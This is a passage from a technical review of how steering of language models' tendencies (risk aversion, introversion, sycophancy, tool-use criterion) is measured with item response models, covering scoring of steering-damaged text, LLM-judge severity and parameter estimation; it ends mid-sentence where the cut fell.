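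For each model and tendency, the researchers calculated the correlation between the prompt's number and the estimated θ. The correlation was at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 cases, including all twelve for colour preference but only four of the twelve for introversion.

The lowest correlations were 0.12, 0.30 and 0.41. In the five cases below, a single prompt level caused the low value, though Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe some of the low values as resistance to the prompts. The last column shows the correlation without that level, recalculated from the published estimates except for o1, where the figure is the researchers' own.

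| Model and tendency | Correlation | Unusual estimate | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 14B, introversion | 0.12 | +2.74 at prompt −3 | about 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, introversion | 0.30 | +3.16 at prompt −3 | about 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, risk aversion | 0.41 | +3.64 at prompt −2 | about 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, introversion | 0.60 | +1.44 at prompt −3 | 0.99 |
| o1, ultracrepidarianism | 0.72 | −13.68 at prompt −3 | above 0.95 |

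The last two estimates, for GPT-4o and o1, contain almost no information. The estimate for GPT-4o has a standard error of 1.96, and the fitted curve explained none of the variation in the model's answers. The estimate for o1 has a standard error of 393.

The first three estimates have small standard errors but the wrong sign. Nemotron, for example, appeared extremely sociable when it was prompted to be extremely isolated. The two-sided curve may be one cause, because a failure is evidence that θ lies outside the interval but does not show on which side. If a strongly steered model fails nearly every question, a θ far above the intervals may fit about as well as one far below them. Upper limits of +3 that should be infinite make this worse, because they allow a failure to be attributed to a high θ even where a high θ could not have caused it. The researchers could check this by looking at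 which wrong options the model chose, since a model that always picks the solitary option is clearly not failing because it is too sociable.

### Correlation and distance

A correlation measures how closely the estimates follow a straight line, not how far they move. Two of the models show the difference on colour preference:

| Prompt level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
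| Llama 3.3 70B, estimated θ | −2.80 | −1.39 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, estimated θ | −1.25 | −0.81 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.21 |

The correlations are 0.96 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen, so by this measure the two models are about equally steerable. The slopes of the best-fitting lines are 0.81 for Llama and 0.38 for Qwen, so Llama moved about twice as far per prompt level. A ranking of models by how far prompts move them should use the slope or the shifts themselves.

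The shifts also allow a rough test of the steering equation, because every model received equivalent prompts. If a shift is the prompt's strength multiplied by the model's susceptibility, the ratio of Llama's shift to Qwen's should be the same at every level. Measured from level 0, the ratio is 1.9 at −3, 1.4 at −2, 2.7 at +2 and 2.8 at +3. The shifts at −1 and +1 are too small to give useful ratios. The standard errors of the smallest and largest ratios are roughly 0.35 and 0.55, so these data neither confirm nor clearly rule out that strength and susceptibility multiply. Llama's estimates at the extremes are also close to the ends of the rubric's scale, where the questions can't measure further movement.

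The results also show why a neutral prompt is a poor substitute for an unsteered run. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 3B had an estimated risk aversion of −2.79, the most risk-seeking of the twelve models. The estimate was +1.33 with the prompt that specified no systematic preference and −0.27 with the prompt for unconditional risk-seeking. The risk-seeking prompt therefore appears to have worked when compared with the neutral prompt, but appears to have made the model less risk-seeking when compared with no prompt.

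### Predicting success on other tasks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether their annotations help predict which questions on other benchmarks a model will answer correctly. The first test used 360 questions about short texts. Half could not be answered from the text, so a model that tends to answer anyway should do badly on that half. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, for each model under the prompts −2, 0 and +2. Its inputs were ratings of each question on 18 dimensions of ability, either alone or with the annotated intervals.

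The classifier's accuracy was measured by the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703 at level −2, from 0.673 to 0.689 at level 0 and from 0.670 to 0.689 at level +2. The effect varied between models, with the AUROC rising from 0.671 to 0.716 for o1 at level 0 but falling from 0.633 to 0.613 for GPT-4o at level +2.

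The second test used six existing benchmarks not designed around a tendency. Adding the intervals made no significant difference (+0.0015) when the classifier had seen other questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks it had not seen, which is the more useful setting, adding them raised the AUROC slightly, by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of twelve models.

These gains are better evidence for the question annotations than for the estimates of θ. The classifier received only properties of the questions, and θ could not have helped it distinguish a model's successes from its failures under one prompt, because θ is constant for that model and prompt. A direct test of θ would estimate it on the synthetic questions, use it in the success curve to predict the model's probability of success on new tasks, and compare those predictions with the model's results.

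The researchers showed that interval width matters. On the 360 questions, replacing each interval with its midpoint lowered the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.017, and the drop was statistically significant in five of six comparisons.

### A battery of 28 tendencies

In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extended the method to 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness, need for power, psychopathy and the Big Five personality traits. It contains rubrics and 8,376 questions with annotated intervals. GPT-4o wrote each question to separate two neighbouring levels, such as −2 and −1, and stored the intended interval. GPT-5.1 then annotated the questions without seeing those intervals.

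The two intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level on 83.2%. The annotator tended to make short intervals that ended at 0 too long and long ones too short, so exact agreement was 60% for intervals from −2 to +3 but 8% for those from 0 to +3. Exact agreement also ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy.

An error of one level is large in this model. In the example with the guaranteed $500, an agent at θ = −2 has a 17% chance of success under the curve, but the chance would be 52% if the true lower limit were −2 instead of −1. Over the whole battery the errors nearly cancel, and the centres of the intervals move by only 0.05 levels on average. The errors may not cancel for a researcher who uses only the questions that separate two particular levels, such as 0 and +1.

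Agreement between two language models that use the same rubric also doesn't show that the intervals describe behaviour, because both models could misread the rubric in the same way. The release contains no estimates of any model's tendency, so researchers still need to check whether models at a given level pass the questions that the intervals predict they will pass. The battery currently provides question difficulties that a future steering study could use, but it has no results about steering yet.

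### Willingness to act and ability to judge

Before using a tool, an AI agent has to decide whether the situation calls for it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated two reasons for getting this wrong. *Sensitivity* is how well a model distinguishes cases that call for action from cases that don't. The *criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it acts. These ideas come from signal-detection theory, which defines them for a yes-or-no task as

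sensitivity = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of cases calling for action in which the model acts, F is the share of other cases in which it acts, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. If steering raises H from 60% to 80% and F from 20% to 40%, sensitivity stays at 1.09, while the criterion falls from 0.29 to −0.29. If the two kinds of case are equally common, accuracy is 70% before and after steering, so average accuracy would show no effect even though the model acts much more readily.

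Dong and colleagues also built a test with a graded measure of evidence. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The evidence score E is the number of steps by which the tool brings the situation closer to normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a room that is two steps too dry, and −2 in one that is three steps too wet. Language models annotated what each tool does, and a fixed rule then calculated the scores for 1,880 questions. For each of 44 models, the researchers fitted

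P(yes) = σ(a(E − c)),

where a is sensitivity and c is the criterion. This has the form of the two-parameter model, except that a belongs to the language model instead of the question, and the rule supplies the difficulty, which is −E.

The logistic curve fits only roughly. The share of "yes" answers jumped between E = −1 and E = 0 and was nearly flat on either side, so models reacted to whether a tool would help or harm but hardly to how much. A step function predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did. Differences in calculated difficulty therefore don't always produce differences in behaviour, and the same could be true of difficulties from a rubric.

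For activation steering, the researchers used a direction that predicted a model's own "yes" and "no" answers. They added it to five models and measured the effect on 600 examples from When2Call, a benchmark on when to call a tool. The criterion moved towards acting in all five. The largest change was in Mistral-Small-24B, whose rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%. In three of the five models, the shift was at least three times as large as with random vectors of the same length. When the researchers extended the test to sixteen models, eleven moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed both control tests.

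In the steering equation, changing only the criterion adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. A change in sensitivity would make responsiveness depend on the evidence, moving questions with strong evidence further than those with weak evidence. Stable sensitivity is therefore some support for a constant shift. However, the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value, so the stability partly resulted from their selection.

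Better evidence comes from a related experiment in which four models were trained to imitate steered copies of themselves. On five other benchmarks, the AUROC for separating the two kinds of case by answer probabilities changed by no more than about 0.02. These models were retrained rather than steered, but they were trained to match steered models.

A shift in the criterion may also reflect a preference for the word "yes". To measure this, Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. If c is 3.5 with the original wording and −2.5 with the reversed wording, the real criterion is the average, 0.5, and a preference for answering "no" adds 3 with the original wording and subtracts 3 with the reversed one. Most of the shift in the retrained models changed sign when the wording was reversed, so on these questions it was mainly a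 preference for "yes". On two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the criterion still moved further in the retrained models than in models trained only to favour "yes", so the effect was not just a preference for that word.

The study isolates question difficulty, using the evidence score, and the model's starting criterion, which corresponds to a baseline tendency. It does not separate each vector's potency from the model's susceptibility.

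### Tracing the effect through confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence while it answered 500 multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. They built the steering vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers and scaled it to 3% of the typical length of the activations. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

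Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering's two effects on this rate, a rise of 38 percentage points and a fall of 21, are nearly equal in size when converted to log-odds (+1.62 and −1.65). The conversion is approximate because it uses averages over questions and layers, but the near-symmetry is consistent with a steering effect that is roughly linear in the dose on the log-odds scale.

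The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They estimated that 67.1% of the effect came through a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% through a change in the decision policy, meaning how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. The confidence shift's share was 71.0% when they included question difficulty as a covariate.

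For this adjustment, Kumaran and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs. The b in the steering equation would instead measure how much a question lowers the chance of abstaining. A question can be hard to answer without making a model likely to abstain, for example if it has a tempting wrong answer. Another step in their analysis, subtracting each question's unsteered confidence from its steered confidence, comes closer to removing b.

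The large share attributed to the confidence route is also less informative than it seems. The model always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained exactly when its confidence in abstaining exceeded its confidence in every real answer. The first intermediate variable is the change in the gap between these confidences. This is close to a finer-grained measure of abstention itself, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising.

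The study controls for differences between questions but doesn't estimate how responsive each question is to steering. Because it uses one model and one recipe for the vector, it also can't separate the vector's potency from the model's susceptibility.

### A separate starting point for each input

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) ran the study closest in form to the steering equation, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters whether they supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". For each model, they used the direction in which the activations varied most as the steering vector. They steered the models on 175 such statements and on 175 news headlines, which the models had to judge as positive or negative.

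For each model and task, they fitted a mixed-effects regression, which combines effects shared by all inputs with effects specific to each one:

yᵢ = β₀ + uᵢ + β·α + error.

Here yᵢ is the model's response to input i on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the steering strength, and uᵢ is the difference between input i's starting point and the average. The sum β₀ + uᵢ corresponds to θ − b, so the regression separates where an input starts from how far steering moves it. However, it uses probabilities rather than log-odds and has a single slope β for all inputs, which is equivalent to setting every k to 1.

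Steering had a significant effect in all eight models, but the coefficients don't measure how susceptible each model is to steering. For each model, Lu and colleagues tested eleven steering strengths within the widest range over which the average response kept moving in one direction, and rescaled that range to run from −1 to 1. A model that needed steering ten times as strong as another for the same effect could therefore have the same coefficient.

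Several coefficients are also too large to be ordinary slopes. With eleven evenly spaced strengths from −1 to 1, a response between 0 and 1 can have a slope of at most about 0.68, but Qwen2.5-32B has a coefficient of 0.913 for rating headlines. The researchers probably standardised the variables first. In that case the coefficients are much like the correlations of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, and a high value means that responses closely tracked the steering strength, not that they changed by a large amount.

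The models' ranking also depended on the task. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest of the eight coefficients for rating statements (0.911) but the second lowest for classifying headlines (0.610).

### Inputs that respond differently

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) provides evidence that a single slope for all inputs is too simple. Steering reduced a model's agreement with users much more on some topics than on others, and the model's unsteered behaviour predicted these differences. Across 25 topics, the size of the steering effect had a correlation of 0.88 with dual-stance consistency, which reflects how far the unsteered model agrees with a user whichever side of a question the user takes. The same regression was used to predict the effect on 12 new topics before steering, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the results.

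The differences between topics look more like differences in responsiveness than in difficulty, because the pattern was not explained by agreement having more room to fall where it starts high. The ethics of zoos was the one clear exception among the new topics. The model agreed with both sides before steering, and the regression predicted an effect of 72%, but the actual effect was 24%. An unsteered test may therefore give a useful first estimate of responsiveness, but it can't replace steering the input and measuring the change.

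Lu and colleagues have published their models' responses, so researchers could add differences in responsiveness to that analysis without a new experiment. They would convert the probabilities to log-odds, go back to the original steering strengths, and fit a separate starting point and slope for each statement or headline. This would give each input a difficulty and a responsiveness. For each model, they could still estimate only the product of potency and susceptibility, because every model had its own vector.

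## How should success be scored when strong steering damages the text?

The steering equation predicts the log-odds of success, so its parameters mean different things under different definitions of success. In a multiple-choice test, success is simply choosing the letter that shows the concept. In free text, a model steered towards mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge can fail in several ways, such as leaving the bridge out or repeating the word "bridge" until the answer ends. If success requires only that the concept appear, the susceptibility s measures how easily the model moves towards the concept. If the answer must also be usable, s also depends on how much disturbance the model tolerates, and a model that is very easy to steer can get an estimate of s near zero.

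### Three ratings and one total

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering vectors, prompts and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, the steered models answered 10 ordinary user requests at 14 strengths. Another language model, the judge, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The total is the harmonic mean:

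total = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same total but sets it to 0 whenever any rating is 0. The table compares this score with an ordinary mean.

| Push | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Excessive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

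The harmonic mean gives zero to a fluent answer that ignores the concept, which is better than the 1.33 an ordinary mean would give. However, it also gives zero when excessive steering ruins the text, although the first case calls for stronger steering and the second for weaker. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 19 score zero. An analyst who fits an item response model to these scores can't distinguish an input on which the vector had no effect from one on which it made the text incoherent.

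For each method and concept, AxBench chose the strength with the highest total score on five of the requests and reported the result on the other five. Using separate requests keeps a lucky choice of strength from inflating the result, but reporting only one strength doesn't show how the score changes as steering gets stronger. Difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.24 out of 2, and prompts averaged 0.89. The 0.24 average doesn't show whether the concept was usually missing or the text was usually broken.

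*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) repeated part of the benchmark with new labels for the steered features. It used the total score to choose the steering strength but checked the labels with the concept rating alone, because the total also reflects the model's own abilities. Susceptibility should likewise be measured separately from those abilities.

### Success that rises and then falls

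*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?*) studied 50 behaviours by steering Llama 3.1 8B at one layer with multipliers from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 on trait expression, coherence and relevance, in a separate call for each. Trait expression rose at small multipliers, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest multipliers. Mean coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompts.

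Over this range, the slope of the trait score was negative for most personas. Most of the range lay beyond the peak, so an analyst who fitted the straight-line steering equation would wrongly conclude that these vectors push the model away from the target. The position of the peak depended on the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked at higher multipliers than those built from fewer.

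Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models as they summarized articles, using strengths from −5 to 5 and usually 250 articles per setting. In their main example, the summary's focus on the chosen topic rose up to a strength of 2 and fell at 5. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that fitted the steering, such as cheerful details that were not in the article, then repeated words associated with the steering vector. Larger models withstood stronger steering.

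A fluency rating would catch the second stage but could miss the first, because an invented fact can be fluent. A usable summary therefore also has to be faithful to the source. Some concepts can be steered further than others before the text is damaged. Sentiment changed steadily at strengths that did little harm, while toxicity in Llama 8B appeared only at strengths of 2 and above, when text quality had already dropped. In that case no dose gives a toxic summary of normal quality, and a half-effect dose calculated from toxicity alone would not show this.

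The broadest comparison is the October 2026 suite of Yang and colleagues, which has 15 metrics and covers 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. They plotted the concept rating against an average of eleven kinds of degradation, including losses in fluency, mathematics and truthfulness. Both generally rose with steering strength. No activation steering method beat a well-written prompt on concept rating without also causing more damage. Weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated metric, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, so the side effects of weak steering depend on the vector's direction as well as its size.

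### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

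The researchers used 38 questions and between 4,500 and 5,000 steered answers per model. For each steering direction, they set the strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%, while the other four models, all smaller, improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they leave out answers in which a model returned to the question without comment.

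Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated steering strength, and at higher strengths the text degenerated into repetition. When the researchers applied the same strength to every direction, the restart rate peaked at only 2.7%, because that strength was too high for some directions and too low for others.

An answer of this kind shows the concept in its first half and answers the question in its second. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether the judge rates the first attempt, the last one or the whole text. If answers are cut off after 128 tokens, as in AxBench, the judge may see only the first attempt, whatever the evaluator decided. When the rate of successful recovery is 3.8%, the choice hardly affects an average score. It matters more if the prompt tells the model to get back on track whenever it goes off topic, which raised the rate to 14.8%.

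### One model, four estimates of its susceptibility

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of outcome and curve can matter. Suppose that, at any given dose d, the log-odds that the concept appears are −3 + 2d, the log-odds that the text is usable are 5 − 2d, and the two outcomes are independent.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
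| Text usable | 99% | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 26% | 53% | 26% | 5% |

The concept's log-odds rise by 2 per unit of dose. An analyst who has only the bottom row would get these estimates instead:

| Analysis, in log-odds | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Straight line, both outcomes combined, doses 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Straight line, both outcomes combined, doses 0 to 2 | 1.6 |
| Curve with a squared term, both outcomes combined, doses 0 to 4 | 2.9 at dose 0 |
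| Straight line, concept alone, doses 0 to 4 | 2 |

The simplest remedy is to restrict the range, as in the second row. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend searching for the best dose only below the point at which the output clearly degenerates. This assumes that little damage occurs inside the range, but some does in the example, so the slope is 1.6 instead of 2. Restricting the range also assumes that one limit suits all inputs, although their theory predicts that the dose at which a token's probability peaks varies with the context.

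Analysts should set the limit on steering strength using a measure of damage, not the success rate. Yang and colleagues end their curves at the highest concept rating, which is reasonable for a plot of trade-offs. But doing the same before fitting an item response model would discard the observations that contradict a rising curve. Choosing which strengths to test is a separate question of benchmark design.

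The third row allows the curve to turn down:

logit P = θ − b + s·τ·k·d − q·d²,

where q sets how quickly the curve bends. The peak is at d = s·τ·k/(2q). The two-sided logistic model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is another curve of this type. Either one can describe the data well and find the best dose for a product. But the squared term forces the log-odds to fall as they rose, and s now describes the slope only at dose 0. That slope is almost half as large again as the true one in the example, because the curve has to bend early in order to come down. The analyst also needs doses on both sides of the peak.

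### Two outcomes instead of one

Fitting concept and usability separately avoids these distortions:

logit P(concept) = θ − b + s·τ·k·d
logit P(usable) = g − h·d.

Here g is how reliably the text is usable without steering, and h is the damage per unit of dose. For small doses, d² may fit the damage better than d, because in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory the added prediction error grows with the square of the dose. The example then has two half-effect doses, with the concept appearing in half the answers at 1.5 and half the answers becoming unusable at 2.5. A developer can choose a dose between the two, and a researcher can compare s between models without h affecting the comparison.

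Results from Yang and colleagues show why it is useful to report outcomes separately. They built interventions from English data and tested them in English and four other languages. The table gives results on Gemma-2-2B for difference-in-means vectors and for FLAS, a trained network that generates the intervention from a description of the concept. Each value is the change from the unsteered model in a score that runs from 0 to 2.

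| | Difference in means, English | Difference in means, other languages | FLAS, English | FLAS, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Share of the gain in total score retained | – | 46% | – | 43% |

The two methods transfer about equally badly by total score, but the separate ratings show different reasons. The difference-in-means vectors expressed the concept just as well in the new languages but did more than twice as much damage. FLAS lost more than half its effect on the concept, while its damage to relevance shrank slightly. In the steering equation, the change for difference-in-means would appear mainly as a larger h, and the change for FLAS mainly as a smaller s·τ.

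The two-outcome model assumes that a judge can recognise the concept in damaged text. Bas and Novak's results suggest that this assumption fails at high doses, because the trait score fell even though the judge rated it separately from coherence. A string of fragments may contain too little meaning to express sycophancy or a vegan's opinions. When text is that damaged, the concept rating has no clear interpretation, so the analyst should fit the concept curve only to doses at which most of the text is still readable.

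### Why dropping broken answers biases the estimate

Another option is to discard incoherent answers and calculate the success rate from the rest. This would give the right slope in the example above only because the example assumes that the concept and the breakdown are independent. In practice, a vector that moves an input a long way probably also disturbs it more.

Suppose half the inputs respond strongly to a vector and half weakly, and the concept appears in 10% of each group's answers before steering. If all the text stayed readable at dose 2, the concept would appear in 95% of the first group's answers and 30% of the second's, or 62.5% overall. But if 80% of the first group's answers and 10% of the second's become unreadable and are excluded, the concept appears in only 42% of the remaining answers. The estimated shift in log-odds is then 1.9 instead of 2.7, so the model looks less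 susceptible than it is.

The bias can also go the other way. If a model produces nonsense whenever it fails to show the concept, discarding the nonsense leaves only the successes. A model that produces nonsense on 70% of inputs and shows the concept on the other 30% would score 100%.

Giving each input its own difficulty and responsiveness corrects for which inputs are missing, but not for which answers to the same input are missing, for example when steering had the most effect on the answers that broke. Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing, along with items for which the judge gave no clear number. If the refusal rate changes with the dose, leaving refusals out changes the shape of the dose curve. Counting broken answers as a separate outcome keeps them in the data.

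### Ratings with more than two levels

A 0-to-2 rating contains more information than a yes or no, and an analyst loses some of it by deciding that only a 2 counts as success. The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, keeps all the levels. It uses one S-curve for the chance of a rating of at least 1 and another for the chance of a 2. With steering added, and with discrimination left out for simplicity, it becomes

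logit P(rating ≥ m) = θ − b − tₘ + s·τ·k·d,

where tₘ is the threshold for rating m. The thresholds have to increase with m. If θ − b = −2, t₁ = −1 and t₂ = 1, the ratings change as follows:

| Push (s·τ·k·d) | Rating 0 | Rating 1 | Rating 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

The middle rating becomes more common and then less common as the dose rises, even when nothing is damaged. The model assumes that the ratings are ordered and that steering raises the log-odds of passing each threshold by the same amount. With a positive effect, the chance of a 2 always rises with the dose, so the model cannot represent a score that rises and then falls. It therefore suits the concept rating at moderate doses and, with a negative slope, fluency, but not the harmonic mean, which is zero at both ends of the dose range.

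A judge of steered text may give the middle rating of 1 because the case is unclear rather than because the concept is half present. When Cong and colleagues tested language models as graders of short answers, the errors on difficult answers increasingly fell into the category "partially correct". Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted graded response models to seven judges. On three criteria for rating dialogue, they found that a five-point scale gave more reliable quality estimates than a three-point one, and seven points brought no consistent further gain.

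An evaluator can ask several yes-or-no questions of increasing strictness instead of adding levels. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi et al., 2026) did this for search results with five questions. The easiest was whether a document's topic was related to the query, and the hardest was whether the document treated the topic in depth. A two-parameter model used the answers to put documents from different queries on one scale. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.017 for the judge's answers and 0.054 for 7,080 grades from 46 people. The comparison with people's grades is the better test, since a model can predict a judge's answers accurately even if the judge is wrong. For steering, the questions might ask whether the concept appears at all, whether it affects the main point, and whether it dominates the answer.

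### The judge as a source of error

All these models need ratings, and the ratings depend on who gives them. *Severity* is a judge's general tendency to give low ratings. A second property, consistency, determines how closely the ratings follow the quality of the text. Both can enter the steering equation:

logit P = a·(θ − b + s·τ·k·d − ρ),

where ρ is the judge's severity and a is its consistency. If the same judge rates every answer, ρ cancels when the analyst subtracts the unsteered log-odds from the steered ones, but a does not. A judge with a = 0.5 makes every model look half as susceptible as a judge with a = 1. Estimates of s from different judges are therefore not comparable unless the judges have rated some of the same answers.

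Judges can differ widely in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average marks of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, even though all the judges correlated similarly with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 200 points from every mark a judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged.

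Severity also changed in all five comparisons between model versions, by up to 133 points. Suppose a judge rates the unsteered answers, and the provider updates it before it rates the steered ones. If the update raises ρ by 0.5, a true shift of 2 in log-odds looks like 1.5. Rating all the answers with one fixed version, in random order, avoids this problem. Asking the same judge several times doesn't. Sunkavalli found that repetition made the marks more stable but not more accurate.

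Consistency varies with the judge and the criterion. Choi and colleagues made small changes to the judges' instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much these changed the relation between ratings and estimated quality. For the fluency of summaries, the coefficient of variation was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, where the acceptable limit was 0.10. None of the seven judges was acceptable on every criterion.

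Judges can also broadly agree with people about quality but find different cases hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models, with terms for severity and for each rating criterion, to ratings that people and 17 language models gave to 1,600 summaries. It counted a case as hard if the ratings were unusually far from the fitted model's predictions. Between expert raters and the larger language models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for estimated quality but only 0.09 for hardness. In the full comparison, 75% of the ratings for factual consistency were hard for the language models and 51% for people. This is worrying for steering, because invented facts were the first sign of damage in the summarisation study.

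Assigning each judge a single severity may be too simple. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a judge's severity may differ between the subjects being rated and may drift during rating. In a steering study, it would be most damaging if severity changed with the dose. If a judge becomes stricter about the concept as the text gets worse, the analyst will see a smaller slope, or an inverted U, and can't tell from that judge's ratings alone whether the model or the judge caused it.

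One possible cause is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences separate ratings. A judge may give text a lower concept rating because the text is broken, and this could explain some of the fall in published trait scores. Sunkavalli found that rating each criterion in a separate call halved the halo effect. Bas and Novak used separate calls, so the halo effect is a less likely explanation for their results, but still a possible one.

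*Rating the Raters* (2026) treats a poor fit to the Rasch model as information about the raters, the items or the construct, rather than a reason to change the model. If ratings fit well at low doses and badly at high ones, the concept may no longer be well defined for the high-dose text. Human ratings can help distinguish this from a fault in the judge. In Sunkavalli's study, human marks on 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. A similar set for steering would need answers from every dose, including broken answers, and the human raters would first have to agree on whether a page that repeats the word "happy" counts as joyful.

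## How are the parameters estimated and checked with few models?

The word "calibration" has two meanings here. *Item calibration* means estimating the parameters of the inputs, such as difficulty b and responsiveness k, from the models' answers. *Predictive calibration* means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that steering succeeds about 70% of the time where the fitted equation predicts 70%. Neither guarantees the other. For example, precise estimates of b and k still give bad predictions if the effect of steering levels off at doses where the predicted effect keeps rising.

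### When the log-odds are visible

For two-option questions with visible logits, the logit difference already gives the log-odds, so an item response model isn't needed. For one model and one vector, the steering equation is a straight line for each input, with intercept θ − b and slope s·τ·k, and ordinary least squares estimates both.

Suppose the log-odds on one input are −2.1, −0.9 and 0.5 at doses 0, 1 and 2. The best-fitting line starts at −2.13 and rises by 1.3 per unit of dose, so the half-effect dose is 1.64. The line passes within 0.1 of each point. If the experimenter had instead sampled 20 answers at each dose, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.41.

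With several models, the analyst fits a line for each model on each input, then averages each model's slopes over the same set of inputs. If the average k is set to 1, this average is the model's s·τ. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) use a similar cancellation in *The Masked Advantage* to compare about 80 models' answers to the same questions in English and in a local language. They give each question one difficulty and each model a separate ability in each language, so the difficulty cancels when they subtract one language's log-odds from the other's.

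Many steering studies can't use this shortcut. Some providers hide the probabilities, free-text answers have no fixed pair of options, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single next-token probability for the final choice.

### Mixing probabilities with recorded answers

A study may have probabilities for some models and only chosen answers for others. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit one two-parameter model to both. Each observation q contributes

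q·ln P + (1 − q)·ln(1 − P),

where P is the predicted probability. A recorded answer has q = 1 or 0. A probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure. This works if the probabilities and the recorded answers have the same expected value for a given model and input.

In simulations that satisfied this condition, probabilities gave more precise estimates than recorded answers. With 100 models' recorded answers as the starting sample, adding probabilities from 50 models improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding recorded answers from another 100. Adding recorded answers to a sample of probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier recorded answers the same weight as the probabilities.

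The condition failed on real data from 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards of the MMLU knowledge benchmark. The recorded answers tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. One likely reason is that a model that always picks its most probable option is certain to answer correctly when the correct option has a probability of 0.6. The same problem would distort a steering study by making models with only recorded answers look easier to steer. If a vector moves the log-odds from −0.5 to 0.5, the probability rises from 38% to 62%, but the chosen answer changes from always wrong to always right.

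### Likelihood and priors

When the data are ones and zeros, the analyst maximises the logarithm of their probability, the log-likelihood:

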